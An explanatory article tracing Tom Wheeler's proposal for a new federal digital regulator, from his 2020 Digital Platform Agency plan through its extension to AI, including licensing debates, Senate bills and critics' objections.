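# Tom Wheeler's case for a new digital regulatory agency to oversee AI

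## From the FCC to a proposed Digital Platform Agency, 2013–2020

Tom Wheeler is an American businessman, author and former regulator. From 2013 to 2017 he chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency responsible for telephone, broadcasting and internet networks. Since leaving office he has argued that the United States needs a new federal regulator for digital companies. In 2020 he and two co-authors published a detailed plan for a Digital Platform Agency to oversee companies such as Google, Facebook, Amazon and Apple. Experts from industry and the public would draft codes of conduct for the companies, and the agency would approve and enforce them. From 2023 Wheeler extended the idea to artificial intelligence. Congress has not created such an agency.

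### Wheeler's career and his rules at the FCC

Wheeler spent most of his working life in the industries he later regulated. According to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Witness Disclosure Requirement* (2014), he ran the cable industry's trade association from 1979 to 1984, then led several technology companies, and then headed CTIA, the wireless industry's association, from 1992 to 2004. He came to the FCC from Core Capital Partners, a venture capital firm that invests in young internet companies. His lobbying past was an obvious worry. Wheeler answered that he had represented cable and wireless before they became entrenched, and Fortune's *FCC nominee Wheeler is more wonk than water carrier* (2013) accepted this.

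Under Wheeler, the FCC adopted net neutrality rules in 2015 that barred companies selling internet access from slowing down or favouring particular internet traffic. In 2016 it adopted privacy rules that required those companies to get a customer's consent before using or sharing sensitive information such as browsing history.

Neither policy lasted. Congress cancelled the privacy rules in 2017, before their main provisions took effect, and barred the FCC from issuing substantially similar ones. A Republican-led FCC repealed the net neutrality rules the same year, and the commission restored them in 2024 under President Biden, as the Washington Examiner recounts. The Sixth Circuit appeals court struck them down on January 2, 2025. Gibson Dunn's *Sixth Circuit Strikes Down FCC's "Net Neutrality" Order* (2025) lists CTIA, Wheeler's old association, among the challengers. Some state rules remain.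 California has told federal officials that it does not believe it must stop enforcing its own net neutrality law to receive $1.8 billion in broadband money, according to Law360's *Calif. OK With Broadband Rules, But Not Net Neutrality Limits*.

### How a US regulator works, and how antitrust differs

Congress creates a US regulatory agency by passing a statute that sets out what the agency may do. The agency then makes more detailed rules. It normally publishes a proposal, takes public comments, and issues a final rule with its reasons. Companies that object can challenge the rule in federal court, which decides, among other things, whether the agency has stayed within its statute.

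For decades, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024 in *Loper Bright*. Cambridge explains in *Loper Bright Delivers Another Death Blow to Net Neutrality* that judges must now use their independent judgment about what a statute allows.

The net neutrality case shows how much can depend on a statute's old wording. The FCC works under the Communications Act of 1934, which Congress last overhauled in 1996. The amended act regulates "information services" lightly but imposes much heavier duties on "telecommunications services", like those telephone companies have long had. To keep its rules, the FCC had to classify internet access as a telecommunications service. The Sixth Circuit concluded that the best reading of the act ruled this out, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *6th Circuit Invalidates FCC's 2024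 Network Neutrality Order* (2025).

Antitrust law, the law against monopolies and other restraints on competition, applies across the whole economy, and the government mostly enforces it one case at a time. The Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigates a company, sues it, and has to prove that it broke the law. Apart from reviewing large mergers, the agencies act ex post, after the conduct in question. A regulator like the FCC can instead act ex ante, by setting rules for a whole industry before any particular company has done harm.

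At the Brookings Institution's September 2020 webinar *Could a New Digital Platform Agency Protect Consumers from Big Tech?*, Wheeler said that as FCC chairman "you lived by old statutes that didn't reflect digital realities" and worked under procedures from the industrial era. The 1996 overhaul dealt mainly with networks. Google and Facebook did not yet exist, and the companies that run such platforms still fall outside the FCC's jurisdiction. Wheeler concluded that Congress would have to write new law for them, and wanted a new agency to apply it.

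### Why antitrust would not be enough

Wheeler made that argument in full in August 2020, in *New Digital Realities; New Oversight Solutions in the U.S.*, a paper for Harvard's Shorenstein Center written with Phil Verveer and Gene Kimmelman. Verveer had been the government's first lead lawyer in the case that broke up the telephone monopoly AT&T, and Kimmelman, a consumer advocate, had worked in the Justice Department's antitrust division. The three call antitrust useful but insufficient, and they want the new agency to work alongside it.

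They start from the premise that digital markets tend to become dominated by one company. A social network becomes more valuable to each user as more people join (economists call this a network effect), and a company with more users also collects more data, which advertisers pay for. Facebook could beat Myspace in the 2000s by offering a better product. They argue that a newcomer with a better product today would still struggle to sell advertising, because it would have nothing like Facebook's data.

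Antitrust cases move more slowly than digital markets. The AT&T case took about seven and a half years from complaint to settlement, and more than nine until the breakup took effect. The government sued Microsoft in 1998, mainly over how it promoted its web browser, and a court approved the final settlement in 2004. Google released Chrome four years later, and both Microsoft's browser and the rivals the case might have helped soon declined.

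The government may also lose an antitrust case. Over some forty years, US courts have narrowed what counts as a violation. Having a monopoly is legal, and a company breaks the law only if it gains or keeps the monopoly by improper means. If the government wins, the court still has to decide what to order. If a judge tells a dominant company to share its data or network with competitors, someone has to set the price and terms and then watch for evasion for years. The Supreme Court has said that judges are poorly suited to this. Wheeler and colleagues point out that even the scholar Phillip Areeda, a leading critic of such orders, allowed that they could be practical where a regulator already existed to supervise the terms. A new agency would therefore make some antitrust remedies more workable, as well as adding rules of its own.

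Leslie Overton, an antitrust lawyer who had served in the Justice Department, disagreed at the Brookings Institution webinar. (She disclosed that her firm's clients included Google.) She thought existing law could handle the platforms, and she noted that companies would also challenge a regulator's decisions in court, which would take years too. Wheeler's own record supports her point about delay, since the net neutrality dispute ran for almost ten years after the 2015 rules, longer than the AT&T case. Kimmelman conceded that litigation was likely but replied that companies can at least learn from a proposed rule what the agency expects while the lawsuits go on. That is an advantage, though a smaller one than the paper's contrast between slow courts and a nimble agency suggests.

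### Whom the agency would cover, and what it could do

The Digital Platform Agency would concentrate on companies that are "systemically important" because of their economic dominance or because society depends on them. The agency would set the criteria for singling out these companies, much as US financial law singles out institutions whose failure could bring down others. One sign would be bottleneck power, which a service has when most people use only that service for some purpose, so other businesses can reach them only through it. The proposal was meant to spare small companies, but the boundary is not entirely clear because it also called for public oversight of how platforms "of all sizes" gather and control data.

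Congress would give these companies two obligations taken from the common law, the law that judges have built up through their decisions. The first is a duty of care, which requires a company to identify the harm its product or service could foreseeably do and take steps to reduce it. The paper gives the example of railroads, which had to account for the risk that hot cinders from their engines would set fire to barns along the track. It also cites a 1916 case in which a New York court held the carmaker Buick responsible for a faulty wooden wheel that another company had made. For platforms, the duty would mean looking for privacy and security problems at the design stage and handling personal data with care.

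The other obligation, the duty to deal, requires a company that controls something essential to serve everyone who asks, on equal terms, as a ferry operator once had to carry any traveller. Congress included a version of this duty in an 1860 law that required telegraph operators to transmit messages impartially, in the order they received them.

Interoperability, the ability of competing services to connect and exchange data, is the main practical use of the duty to deal. Email already works this way, since a Gmail user can write to someone on a different service. At the Brookings Institution webinar, Yale economist Fiona Scott Morton gave the example of a standard format for images on social networks. People on a new network could then see their friends' Facebook posts, and the new network could compete by offering better privacy or news. Wheeler and colleagues also point to the FCC rule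 that lets customers keep their phone number when they change carriers. They admit that data would be harder, because someone would have to decide which data companies must share, how often, in how much detail and at what price. They see this as work for a specialist agency.

Three commissioners, no more than two from the same party, would run the agency. The president would nominate them and the Senate would confirm them for staggered five-year terms. The authors wanted people with "digital DNA", meaning experience managing digital businesses, and a staff that included computer scientists. The agency could demand documents and testimony, issue injunctions and impose fines. People who claimed that a violation had harmed them could bring a case before the agency or in federal court. The agency would not set prices the way electric utility regulators do, although Verveer acknowledged at the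 webinar that disputes about access would sometimes be about money.

### How the codes would be made

Wheeler and his co-authors accepted the companies' complaint that traditional regulation is too rigid for fast-changing technology. They proposed what Wheeler calls agile regulation, in which a regulator makes rules quickly and revises them often, as software companies do with their products. A Code Council, half industry representatives and half representatives of the public, would draft most of the detailed rules as codes of conduct, through a six-step procedure with deadlines. The agency could adopt, amend or reject each draft, and adopted codes would be binding. If the Council produced nothing acceptable, or if the agency preferred not to use it, the agency could make rules on its own.

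Part of this design comes from personal experience. One of the three authors, evidently Wheeler, had helped the mobile phone industry write a voluntary consumer code, partly to show that it could police itself. Years later, as a regulator, he asked the industry to add a provision on unlocking phones for use on other networks. The large carriers complied, but not every company did. He had also learned from the negotiations that each company can veto a voluntary code, because it needs everyone's agreement. He came to think that industry experts can write workable rules, but that somebody else needs the power to impose them.

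In Axios' *Former government officials argue for a new tech agency*, Wheeler compared the codes to the fire and electric codes that businesses have followed for more than a century. A closer precedent in the paper is the US electricity industry, whose grid reliability policies were voluntary until Congress made standards mandatory after the 2003 Northeast blackout. An industry body drafts the standards under the supervision of a federal commission, which shows that industry experts can write binding rules with a regulator overseeing them. But electric companies generally share an interest in avoiding blackouts, whereas a dominant platform may lose customers if it has to connect with its rivals.

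Britain's open banking program is closer to that situation. In 2016 the UK competition authority ordered the nine largest banks to fund a body to set common technical standards, so that customers could share their account data with competing services. By mid-2020, Wheeler and colleagues report, almost 200 outside providers had authorization and 70 were operating. Those figures show that new providers entered the market, but they do not measure whether customers got better or cheaper banking.

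### Similar proposals, and the small place of AI

Other people were proposing platform regulators at the time. Harold Feld of the advocacy group Public Knowledge had already called for a new law on digital platforms in *The Case for the Digital Platform Act* (2019), for which Wheeler wrote the foreword. In July 2020 the UK competition authority recommended a binding code of conduct for powerful platforms, including Google and Facebook, with a special unit to enforce it. The plan by Wheeler and his co-authors stands out for its permanent Code Council, with half its seats for industry, and for basing the whole statute on old common-law duties.

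AI has only a small part in the 62-page paper. The paper mentions it as one reason why large platforms keep growing: more data makes for better AI, which improves the products, which attract more users and yield still more data. It also calls for the agency to use AI itself, because human staff could not keep up with what the platforms' algorithms do. It proposes no rules for AI systems. When a viewer of the webinar asked whether the agency would deal with AI that had become good at persuading people it targeted individually, Verveer said that the proposal concerned competition and set aside the other harms that platforms cause, "leaving that for others in the future to contend with".

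## Techlash and the extension to AI, 2023

Wheeler turned to AI in two essays for Brookings in April and June 2023. That October he published *Techlash*, which uses American history to argue for a new regulator. The book proposes the same kind of digital agency as the essays and explains why he thinks it should work differently from older agencies such as the FCC.

### The argument of *Techlash*

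The book's subtitle is *Who Makes the Rules in the Digital Gilded Age?* In the first Gilded Age, from the 1870s into the early twentieth century, a few industrialists grew enormously rich.

Wheeler argues that the people who develop a new technology make the rules for it at first, because they see where it is going before others do. Eventually their rules harm other people, and the government has to step in. It did so in the first Gilded Age with antitrust law, the first regulatory agencies, and laws on product and workplace safety. Digital companies are now making the rules as the industrialists once did. But the old agencies copied the rigid management of industrial companies, and digital markets move too fast for that. Wheeler concludes that Congress should create a digital agency that manages itself as digital companies do, concentrating on the main risks and revising its rules often.

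In the Brookings essay *Big Tech won. Now what?* (2023), which condenses the book, Wheeler compares Mark Zuckerberg's motto "Move fast and break things" with a remark by the financier J. P. Morgan that men who own property can do what they like with it. He takes both to mean "We make the rules." He also lists market shares: Google handled 92% of the world's search queries, and Apple had 55% of US smartphone sales. Amazon had 39% of US online retail, a large share but far from a monopoly.

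Wheeler overstates how free the companies have been. In *How Our Last Gilded Age Can Help Us Thrive Today*, his summary of the book, he calls the internet the American economy's "largest ungoverned space". Yet he had acknowledged in an earlier paper, Brookings' *A focused federal agency is necessary to oversee Big Tech*, that the government had prosecuted Facebook for breaking its privacy promises and had brought antitrust suits against large platforms. Congress had also deliberately given the companies part of their freedom through Section 230, an important 1996 provision that protects online services from most lawsuits over what their users post. At the book's launch, which Brookings' *Techlash* (2023) transcribes, Senator Peter Welch said that Section 230 had given the new industry "carte blanche".

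The history is also only partly encouraging, because reform was slow. In *Rebalancing the public and private interest, a regulatory opportunity*, Wheeler recalls that farmers founded the Grange in 1867 to resist the railroads. Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first federal regulatory agency, 20 years later, but the commission did not get real enforcement powers for almost another 20. Wheeler finds hope in this because reform came even though the railroads and other interests "owned members of Congress" at the time. He adds that it needs to come faster now.

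Michael Nelson of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told the launch audience that a comprehensive digital agency had a one-in-a-thousand chance. He blamed campaign finance, regulatory capture (a regulator coming to serve the companies it oversees) and rent-seeking (using politics to win profits or hold back rivals). Nelson had worked on the 1996 telecommunications law in the Clinton White House. He said his team wrote a short bill in 1994, but each part of the industry then inserted language to restrain the others, resulting in a law that contradicted itself and seven years of lawsuits. Senators Welch and Michael Bennet largely agreed about campaign money, but Bennet replied that Congress had still passed a major climate law under the same kind of pressure.

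### Did regulators copy the factory?

Wheeler's case for a new style of regulation depends on his claim that Congress built its regulatory agencies on the principles of Frederick W. Taylor, the engineer who taught factory managers to standardize every task and make workers follow the standard exactly. The dates only partly support this claim. Taylor published *The Principles of Scientific Management* in 1911, 24 years after Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission. The later FTC (1914) and FCC (1934) could have followed Taylor's example, but Wheeler, in his essays and at the launch, points only to a resemblance and cites no legislator who borrowed from Taylor.

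A simpler explanation for much of the delay is the public comment and court review that a new rule has to go through. Congress made most of this standard in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 to give people affected by a rule a say in it. Wheeler and his co-authors did not propose to abolish these steps. The Shorenstein Center's *A New Approach to Regulation* (2020), an appendix to their paper, has the new agency follow the same act. An agency that managed itself like a software company would therefore keep much of the old delay.

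The comparison with software has another weakness. A software company changes its own product and can withdraw a bad update the next day, but a regulator changes what other people have to do, and they need rules that stay the same long enough to plan around. There is still a case for frequent revision, because rules for a technology that changes every few months will go out of date quickly. That case doesn't depend on whether Taylor influenced Congress.

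Wheeler also makes an economic argument: coal is used up when it is burned, but any number of companies can reuse the same data at almost no extra cost, and using it generates more data. This helps explain why digital companies grow so quickly and why one of them often comes to dominate. It gives less support to the idea that codes of conduct would control such companies better than ordinary rules.

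### What reviewers thought

Reviewers liked Wheeler's account of the problem but disagreed about his proposed solution. Publishers Weekly's review of *Techlash* (2023) was persuaded by his argument that technology executives cannot be trusted to regulate themselves, but called his policy recommendations "somewhat unspecific". The reviewer picked out two of them. One would write into law the privacy principles of Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario, who wanted privacy to be the default setting. The other would require interoperability, as the 2020 plan did.

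The Kirkus Reviews reviewer, by contrast, thought *Techlash* offered a "rock-solid plan" but had doubts about the politics. In the reviewer's view, many people distrusted the big technology companies but had not organized to demand regulation, and neither party had anyone like Theodore Roosevelt to lead them. Library Journal called the book's solutions "complicated but feasible".

The complaint about vagueness is fair when applied to Wheeler's short summaries of the book, which describe the new agency mostly by contrasting it with old ones. He had given more detail four months earlier, when he wrote about AI.

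### Why Wheeler thinks AI cannot be slowed

Brookings published Wheeler's first AI essay, *Artificial intelligence is another reason for a new digital agency*, in April 2023. A few weeks earlier, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, had published an open letter asking AI companies to pause their largest training runs for six months. Wheeler thought trying to stop or slow AI was as futile as trying to stop the sunrise. He wrote that the Catholic Church had tried to slow the spread of printing after Gutenberg and failed, even though it could threaten people with eternal damnation.

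Printing is a doubtful comparison. A press was a fairly cheap machine, and printers could set up in any town whose ruler tolerated them. The most advanced AI models of 2023 required enormous computing power, which Wheeler described that June as a barrier to new competitors. A government would find it easier to slow a handful of companies with giant data centers than the Church found slowing printing. His point is stronger for models that anyone can download and run. At the launch in October, he worried that AI had "escaped into the wild" in this form.

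Even if AI cannot be stopped, the government can regulate its effects on people, and Wheeler wanted one specialized agency with "appropriately compensated experts" to do so. The FTC, whose main statute dates from 1914, could deal with AI in its own sector, as could the FCC and the financial regulators, but he argued that their separate decisions would not add up to a national policy.

Paying those experts may be difficult. When Cecilia Kang of the New York Times asked at the launch how the government could compete with AI companies' salaries, Bennet admitted it could not afford the people it needed. He hoped the mission would attract some of them anyway, and that a panel of industry experts would supply more of the knowledge. The panel would help, but it would also make the agency depend on people whose employers it regulates.

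### Three kinds of harm

Wheeler set out the plan more fully in June, in Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation*. He began with how fast AI was moving, noting that OpenAI released GPT-4 four months after ChatGPT, which had gained 100 million users in two months. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had said that nobody in government could get AI oversight right and that he would rather let the companies define reasonable limits. Wheeler answered that the country had already let online platforms regulate themselves for 20 years, and that the result was lost privacy, concentrated markets and widespread misinformation.

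He then divided the harms by how much new law they would need. AI makes some old abuses easier, such as fraud and discrimination. A scammer can use as little as three seconds of someone's recorded voice to fake a call to a relative. An employer's hiring software can reject applicants on illegal grounds. Wheeler thought existing statutes covered these cases and agencies simply had to enforce them. He praised four federal agencies, including the FTC and the Justice Department, for announcing that they would. This is a substantial concession, because it means that some of the most familiar AI harms do not support the case for a new agency.

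AI also worsens the platform abuses that Congress has never dealt with, including the collection of personal data, market dominance, manipulation and misinformation. Wheeler argued that the government could not control AI's contribution to these problems without first tackling the problems themselves. He expected the same companies to dominate AI because they had the most data and computing power. But the essay also notes that ChatGPT caught Google by surprise even though OpenAI had neither a search engine nor a social network, which complicates his point about data. His point about computing power holds up better, because OpenAI relied on Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in it.

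AI may also have effects nobody has foreseen. Wheeler said little about what these might be, and he did not want a debate over "dystopian" outcomes to distract from the systems companies were already building. He relied on the agency to respond as new harms appeared. That makes sense for harms that build gradually, but it would be much less useful against a sudden and very large one, because his procedure starts with the agency describing and measuring the problem.

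### Four obligations

Wheeler wanted AI companies to meet four obligations, whatever the harm. One of these, the duty of care, comes from the 2020 plan, but he now described it more broadly, as a responsibility to identify and mitigate "any potential ill effects". The common-law duty covers harm that a company could reasonably foresee. The difference could be large for AI because, as Wheeler noted, the people who build a model often cannot know exactly what it is doing. If the law used his wording literally, a company might be liable for an effect that no one could have predicted.

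Transparency means that companies keep researching how their models work and give academics, government and civil society groups access to them. Users would learn when they are dealing with an AI system and where its training data came from, and AI-generated audio and video would carry labels. Wheeler pointed to a New York City law that requires employers to tell applicants that they use AI in hiring and to submit the software to outside audits.

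On safety, Wheeler wanted humans to keep AI under supervised control, but he warned that this would not be enough because competition, bad intentions or error could create new dangers. He said companies should at least follow the risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal body that develops technical standards. He said least about responsibility, referring readers to the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which describes how companies can put each of its five rights into practice.

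The NIST framework is voluntary. Wheeler had used a similar NIST framework for network security at the FCC, and he told the launch audience that nobody enforces such frameworks when a company ignores them. He thought that only the duty of care was already enforceable, and that the other three obligations would remain ideals until a regulator turned them into rules.

### How the agency would make a code

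In the April essay, Wheeler proposed that the agency bring in industry experts to write codes with its staff. By June he had added civil society and set out six steps. He wanted the codes to be risk-based, so that a spam filter would face much lighter rules than a system that could endanger someone's safety. They would also be effects-based, addressing what a product does to people and leaving its design to the company.

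The example below is invented to illustrate the procedure and does not come from Wheeler. It concerns children who use companion chatbots, which are AI programs that act as a friend or romantic partner.

1. The agency names an issue and sets a timeline. Here it announces that it will deal with companion chatbots used by people under 18 and allows nine months for a code. Wheeler's essay has a deadline but does not say how long it should be.

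2. The agency publishes its own analysis, which Wheeler compares to a prosecutor's brief, along with possible remedies. In this case it estimates how many children use the chatbots and for how long, and describes conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm. It suggests age checks, a ban on sexual conversations with minors, and referral to a crisis line.

3. A mixed group of experts from industry, civil society and government drafts the code. Chatbot companies, child psychologists, parents' organizations, privacy advocates and agency staff take part. They soon disagree about age checks, because a reliable check may require every adult user to show identification. Wheeler does not explain who would choose the members or how they would settle a dispute. If they all had to agree, any one company could block the code, which is the problem he had met with the wireless industry's voluntary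 code.

4. The group delivers its draft by the deadline, and the agency approves or edits it line by line. It accepts the crisis referrals. It also finds that the draft asks companies only to make "reasonable efforts" to identify children, and replaces those words with a specific test.

5. The approved code becomes binding. When one company keeps allowing sexual conversations with 14-year-olds, the agency penalizes it. The essay gives no size for the penalties, although a fine that would ruin a small developer might be trivial to Google.

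6. An advisory group from industry, universities and civil society tracks the results. After a year it reports that many children have moved to general-purpose chatbots, which can play the same role but fall outside the code. The agency opens a new proceeding to cover them.

The sixth step is the most useful part of the design because it gives someone the job of finding out whether a rule worked. The third is the riskiest. Companies know their products best and can afford to send specialists to every meeting, so they may dominate the drafting even without a majority. The agency's power to edit is a safeguard if its staff can spot a weak clause. Under the 2020 plan, the agency could also make rules itself if the drafters failed to produce an acceptable code. The June essay does not mention that power, and without it, an industry that wants no code would have a reason to stall.

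### The precedents: brokers and the power grid

Wheeler presented this arrangement as established and gave two examples. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body, regulates US brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) develops the power grid standards that the 2020 paper cited, and it works under the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC).

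Others have also found such models attractive. Massad and Jackson (2022) proposed a body similar to FINRA for the crypto industry. In 2024 Christopher Covino, an AI policy fellow writing for CEPA, a transatlantic policy center, recommended the NERC model for AI developers, partly because he thought Republicans and the industry might accept it. Covino would let an industry body both write and enforce the standards. Wheeler would leave companies with less control by giving enforcement to the government and including civil society in the drafting.

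FINRA files proposed rules with the SEC, which takes public comment and then decides whether they are consistent with the securities laws. The SEC can reject a proposal, and it can change FINRA's rules through a separate rulemaking. FERC can approve a NERC standard or send it back, and it can order NERC to write one on a particular subject, but it cannot write the standard itself. Wheeler's agency could edit the draft directly. That would give it more control over drafts than the SEC or FERC has, and would also help the arrangement stay within the constitutional limits on letting private groups write law. But his fourth step depends on this editing power, which neither the SEC nor FERC has tested.

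The SEC can review FINRA's proposals fairly quickly. By law, it must act within 45 days of publishing a proposal, or within about eight months if it opens a full proceeding. FINRA drafts the proposal and consults on it before that. The grid standards took longer to establish. The Northeast blackout happened in August 2003, Congress passed the law in 2005, and NERC filed its first mandatory standards in July 2006, according to the Shorenstein Center appendix. FERC approved 83 of the 107 proposed standards in March 2007, and they became binding that June, nearly four years after the blackout. Much of that time was spent passing a statute and setting up the system, and creating a digital agency would also require both steps.

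Both systems have had problems. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the SEC's oversight of FINRA had varied and needed strengthening. It recommended that the SEC examine how FINRA reviews its own rules, which is roughly the job Wheeler gives his advisory group.

NERC's standards now cover subjects from cybersecurity to solar storms, but it was slow to address cold weather. After a freeze caused blackouts in Texas and the Southwest in February 2011, NERC issued voluntary guidance on preparing power plants for winter. FERC did not approve binding cold-weather standards until August 2021, six months after another freeze cut off power to more than four million Texas homes and businesses. Winter protection costs power companies money, as many AI safeguards would cost AI companies, so a supervisor that waits for the industry to propose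 a rule may wait a long time. Wheeler's agency would at least choose the subject of a rule and set the deadline.

His June essay also makes NERC look newer than it is. Wheeler wrote that Congress created it after power blackouts, but the industry founded it in 1968, as he and his co-authors had correctly reported in 2020. Its standards became compulsory more than 35 years later. FINRA's main predecessor dated from 1939. Covino, who favors the model, concedes that the grid's system evolved over decades. A group drafting the first code for companion chatbots would have no such earlier rules to build on.

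## Licensing, rival bills and objections, from 2023

On May 16, 2023, between Wheeler's two AI essays that spring, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also asked the Senate for a new agency. Altman wanted it to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and revoke the licenses of companies that broke safety standards. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, soon said much the same. Companies Wheeler wanted to regulate now supported his main demand, and in February 2024 he explained where he disagreed with them.

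### Why Wheeler opposed licensing

Wheeler called Altman's proposal "two-thirds of the right idea" in *Licensing AI is not the answer* (Brookings, 2024). He agreed that AI needs standards and an agency to enforce them. He rejected the license because it would shut out everyone without one and leave companies below Altman's threshold with no standards to meet.

Wheeler drew his evidence from the FCC, which oversees more than three million licenses to use the radio spectrum. The government originally expected broadcasters to provide diverse voices, competition and fairness in return for their licenses. Over the years, he wrote, the industry got those conditions weakened or removed, while the licenses continued to protect their holders from competitors. The holders grew rich and used their political influence to preserve this arrangement.

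The FCC has to turn away some applicants for spectrum because nearby stations on the same frequency interfere with each other, but the government would not have to limit the number of AI licenses. It could license every company that passed the same safety tests, much as states license drivers, although expensive tests would still favor large companies.

Wheeler illustrates effects-based regulation with Tickle Me Elmo, a giggling toy that had to meet FCC limits on radio interference. The FCC left the design to the manufacturer, but manufacturers generally have to show that such devices meet the limits before selling them. That requirement is a mild form of licensing, and it has not given any company a monopoly on toys.

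Wheeler's other reason was that open models, which anyone can download and modify, would escape the license. He compared them to pirate radio. The FCC under him once shut down a Brooklyn attic station that was just a laptop connected to an off-the-shelf transmitter. In 2024 he described open models as less powerful than the leading ones but good enough for many uses.

By late 2026 the best open models were only months behind the best closed ones, and the strongest open ones came from China. This strengthens Wheeler's argument, because a US license for the most capable models would delay the spread of a dangerous ability only by months, and Chinese developers could publish their models without one. Even so, that delay could be useful if it gave software companies time to fix the security flaws that a new model can find.

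Pirate AI would be a problem for Wheeler's codes too. His agency could fine a bank that used a downloaded model carelessly, but it could do little about a criminal running the same model at home.

Licensing has since returned to Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would let the government block dangerous models. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. All three would put the new regulator inside the Commerce Department, whereas Wheeler and his co-authors wanted a separate commission.

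### The two Senate bills of 2023

Two days after Altman testified, Senators Bennet and Welch introduced a new version of the Digital Platform Commission Act, which Bennet first proposed in 2022. Axios (2023) reported that the hearing had given the idea momentum. The bill closely resembles Wheeler's 2020 plan. According to Bennet's office (2024), its five-member commission (Wheeler's had three) could investigate companies, make rules and impose fines. It could also give "systemically important" platforms extra duties, such as audits of their algorithms.

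The bill also has a Code Council, which had 18 members in the original version (LexBlog, 2022). The council could propose "voluntary or enforceable" codes, according to bill text quoted by Tech Policy Press, whereas Wheeler wanted every adopted code to be binding. The 2023 version covers AI more explicitly, adding AI-generated content and automated decisions to its definition of an algorithmic process, according to Akin Gump's *Reintroduction of the Digital Platform Commission Act* (2023).

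Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham introduced a longer bill that July. Warren's office, in *Warren, Graham Unveil Bipartisan Bill to Rein in Big Tech* (2023), described a commission that would write rules on competition and privacy and share enforcement with the FTC and the Justice Department. Dominant platforms would need a license and could lose it for repeated violations. The bill defined "dominant" by annual sales and number of US users, according to the Milken Institute.

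Wheeler's complaint about Altman's license does not really apply to Warren and Graham's. A startup would need Altman's license before it could compete with the leading AI companies, but would need Warren and Graham's only after it had become a giant itself. In September 2023, Wheeler and a co-author said they generally supported the direction of both bills, and they did not mention the license.

Neither bill got out of committee. LegiScan's *US SB1671* lists the Bennet–Welch bill as dead, with no action after its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee. The Warren–Graham bill went to the Judiciary Committee and expired when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025.

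Critics also attacked the bills as a threat to free speech, as in Techdirt's *Senators Warren & Graham Want To Create New Online Speech Police Commission*. That article was not about Wheeler, but he faces the same difficulty because he counts misinformation among the harms that need attention. In the Lawfare podcast episode *Former FCC Chair Tom Wheeler on AI Regulation*, Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues (2024) asked him what he would do about it. He praised the British regulator Ofcom for requiring companies to follow certain procedures instead of ruling on particular posts. He admitted that the First Amendment made this hard in the United States and that he did not have the answer.

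### Safety and competition

Wheeler returned to antitrust in July 2024 with Blair Levin, a former FCC chief of staff. The FTC and the Justice Department were then investigating deals between AI companies. In Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024), Wheeler and Levin supported the investigations but worried that fear of antitrust law would keep companies from working together on safety. They wanted the government to say publicly that such work was legal, provided the companies did not share prices or business plans. The two agencies had set a precedent in 2014, when they issued a statement reassuring companies that they could share information about cyberattacks.

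Wheeler and Levin proposed binding safety standards with audits and penalties, to be drafted by a procedure much like Wheeler's from 2023. They did not want to rely on voluntary agreements, since a single careless company can undo the work of the rest. They added that the market should reward companies that exceed the minimum.

In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) shared the concern that antitrust law could discourage useful cooperation, such as joint safety testing. By autumn 2026, AI companies were asking for an antitrust exemption. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse, and the former FTC commissioner Alvaro Bedoya warned of a "cartel of billionaire AI companies".

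Wheeler and Levin's essay gives little support to an exemption that would let companies slow down together. They said safety cooperation should not affect prices, output or the intensity of competition, and an agreement to hold back new models would affect at least output. Their plan would let companies test each other's models, but a joint pause would need another legal basis.

### Are existing laws enough?

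Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, has long said that there is no AI exemption from existing law, and Wheeler quotes her with approval. Wright's *A Reminder From Lina Khan* (2026) reports that she went further in September 2026, writing that the authorities could already charge companies and their chief executives for releasing dangerous products.

Aslam, Jarenwattananon and Summers (2026), in *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI*, interviewed Khan about an op-ed, "There Are Plenty of Laws on the Books to Check the A.I. Giants". Khan cited a 1934 Supreme Court case, *FTC v. Keppel*, about a company that sold children candy with a gambling element. Its competitors had to do the same or lose business. The Court let the FTC stop the practice, even though it was not a crime, because the practice pushed competitors into doing something they thought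 was wrong. Khan argued that the same law could apply to an AI company that takes dangerous risks knowing that its rivals may have to follow.

The FTC has also acted since she left, opening an inquiry in September 2025 into seven companies that offer AI companions. In October 2026 it subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI about safety incidents. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that each demand ran to 50 pages. Anthropic said the investigation could change how it designs its models.

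Wheeler had already conceded that existing law could handle fraud and discrimination, but not the other harms. If the FTC only brings a case after the fact, a company cannot know beforehand how much safety testing is enough. Khan partly agrees, and said in October 2026 that "Congress needs to legislate", according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). She was arguing with the AI companies and the administration, not with Wheeler.

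Congress could give new powers to the FTC instead of creating an agency. Brookings' *Congress eyes establishing a digital regulator* (2023) argues that the FTC could not do both its existing job and the new one well, because it already polices most of the economy. But the essay accepts the FTC as a starting point and notes that the SEC's work began there too. Wheeler objects that old agencies, and the members of Congress who oversee them, keep thinking in old ways. That may be true, but it is a weak reason to wait years for a new agency when an existing one could start sooner. He makes a good case for new rules, but his argument that only a new agency can enforce them is less convincing.

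### Can one agency understand AI?

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, raised several objections with Wheeler on the Lawfare podcast. He said that AI is useful in almost everything the government regulates, and that the United States has never had a department of computers. He suggested that it might be easier to give existing agencies more AI experts than to get a new agency through a deadlocked Congress.

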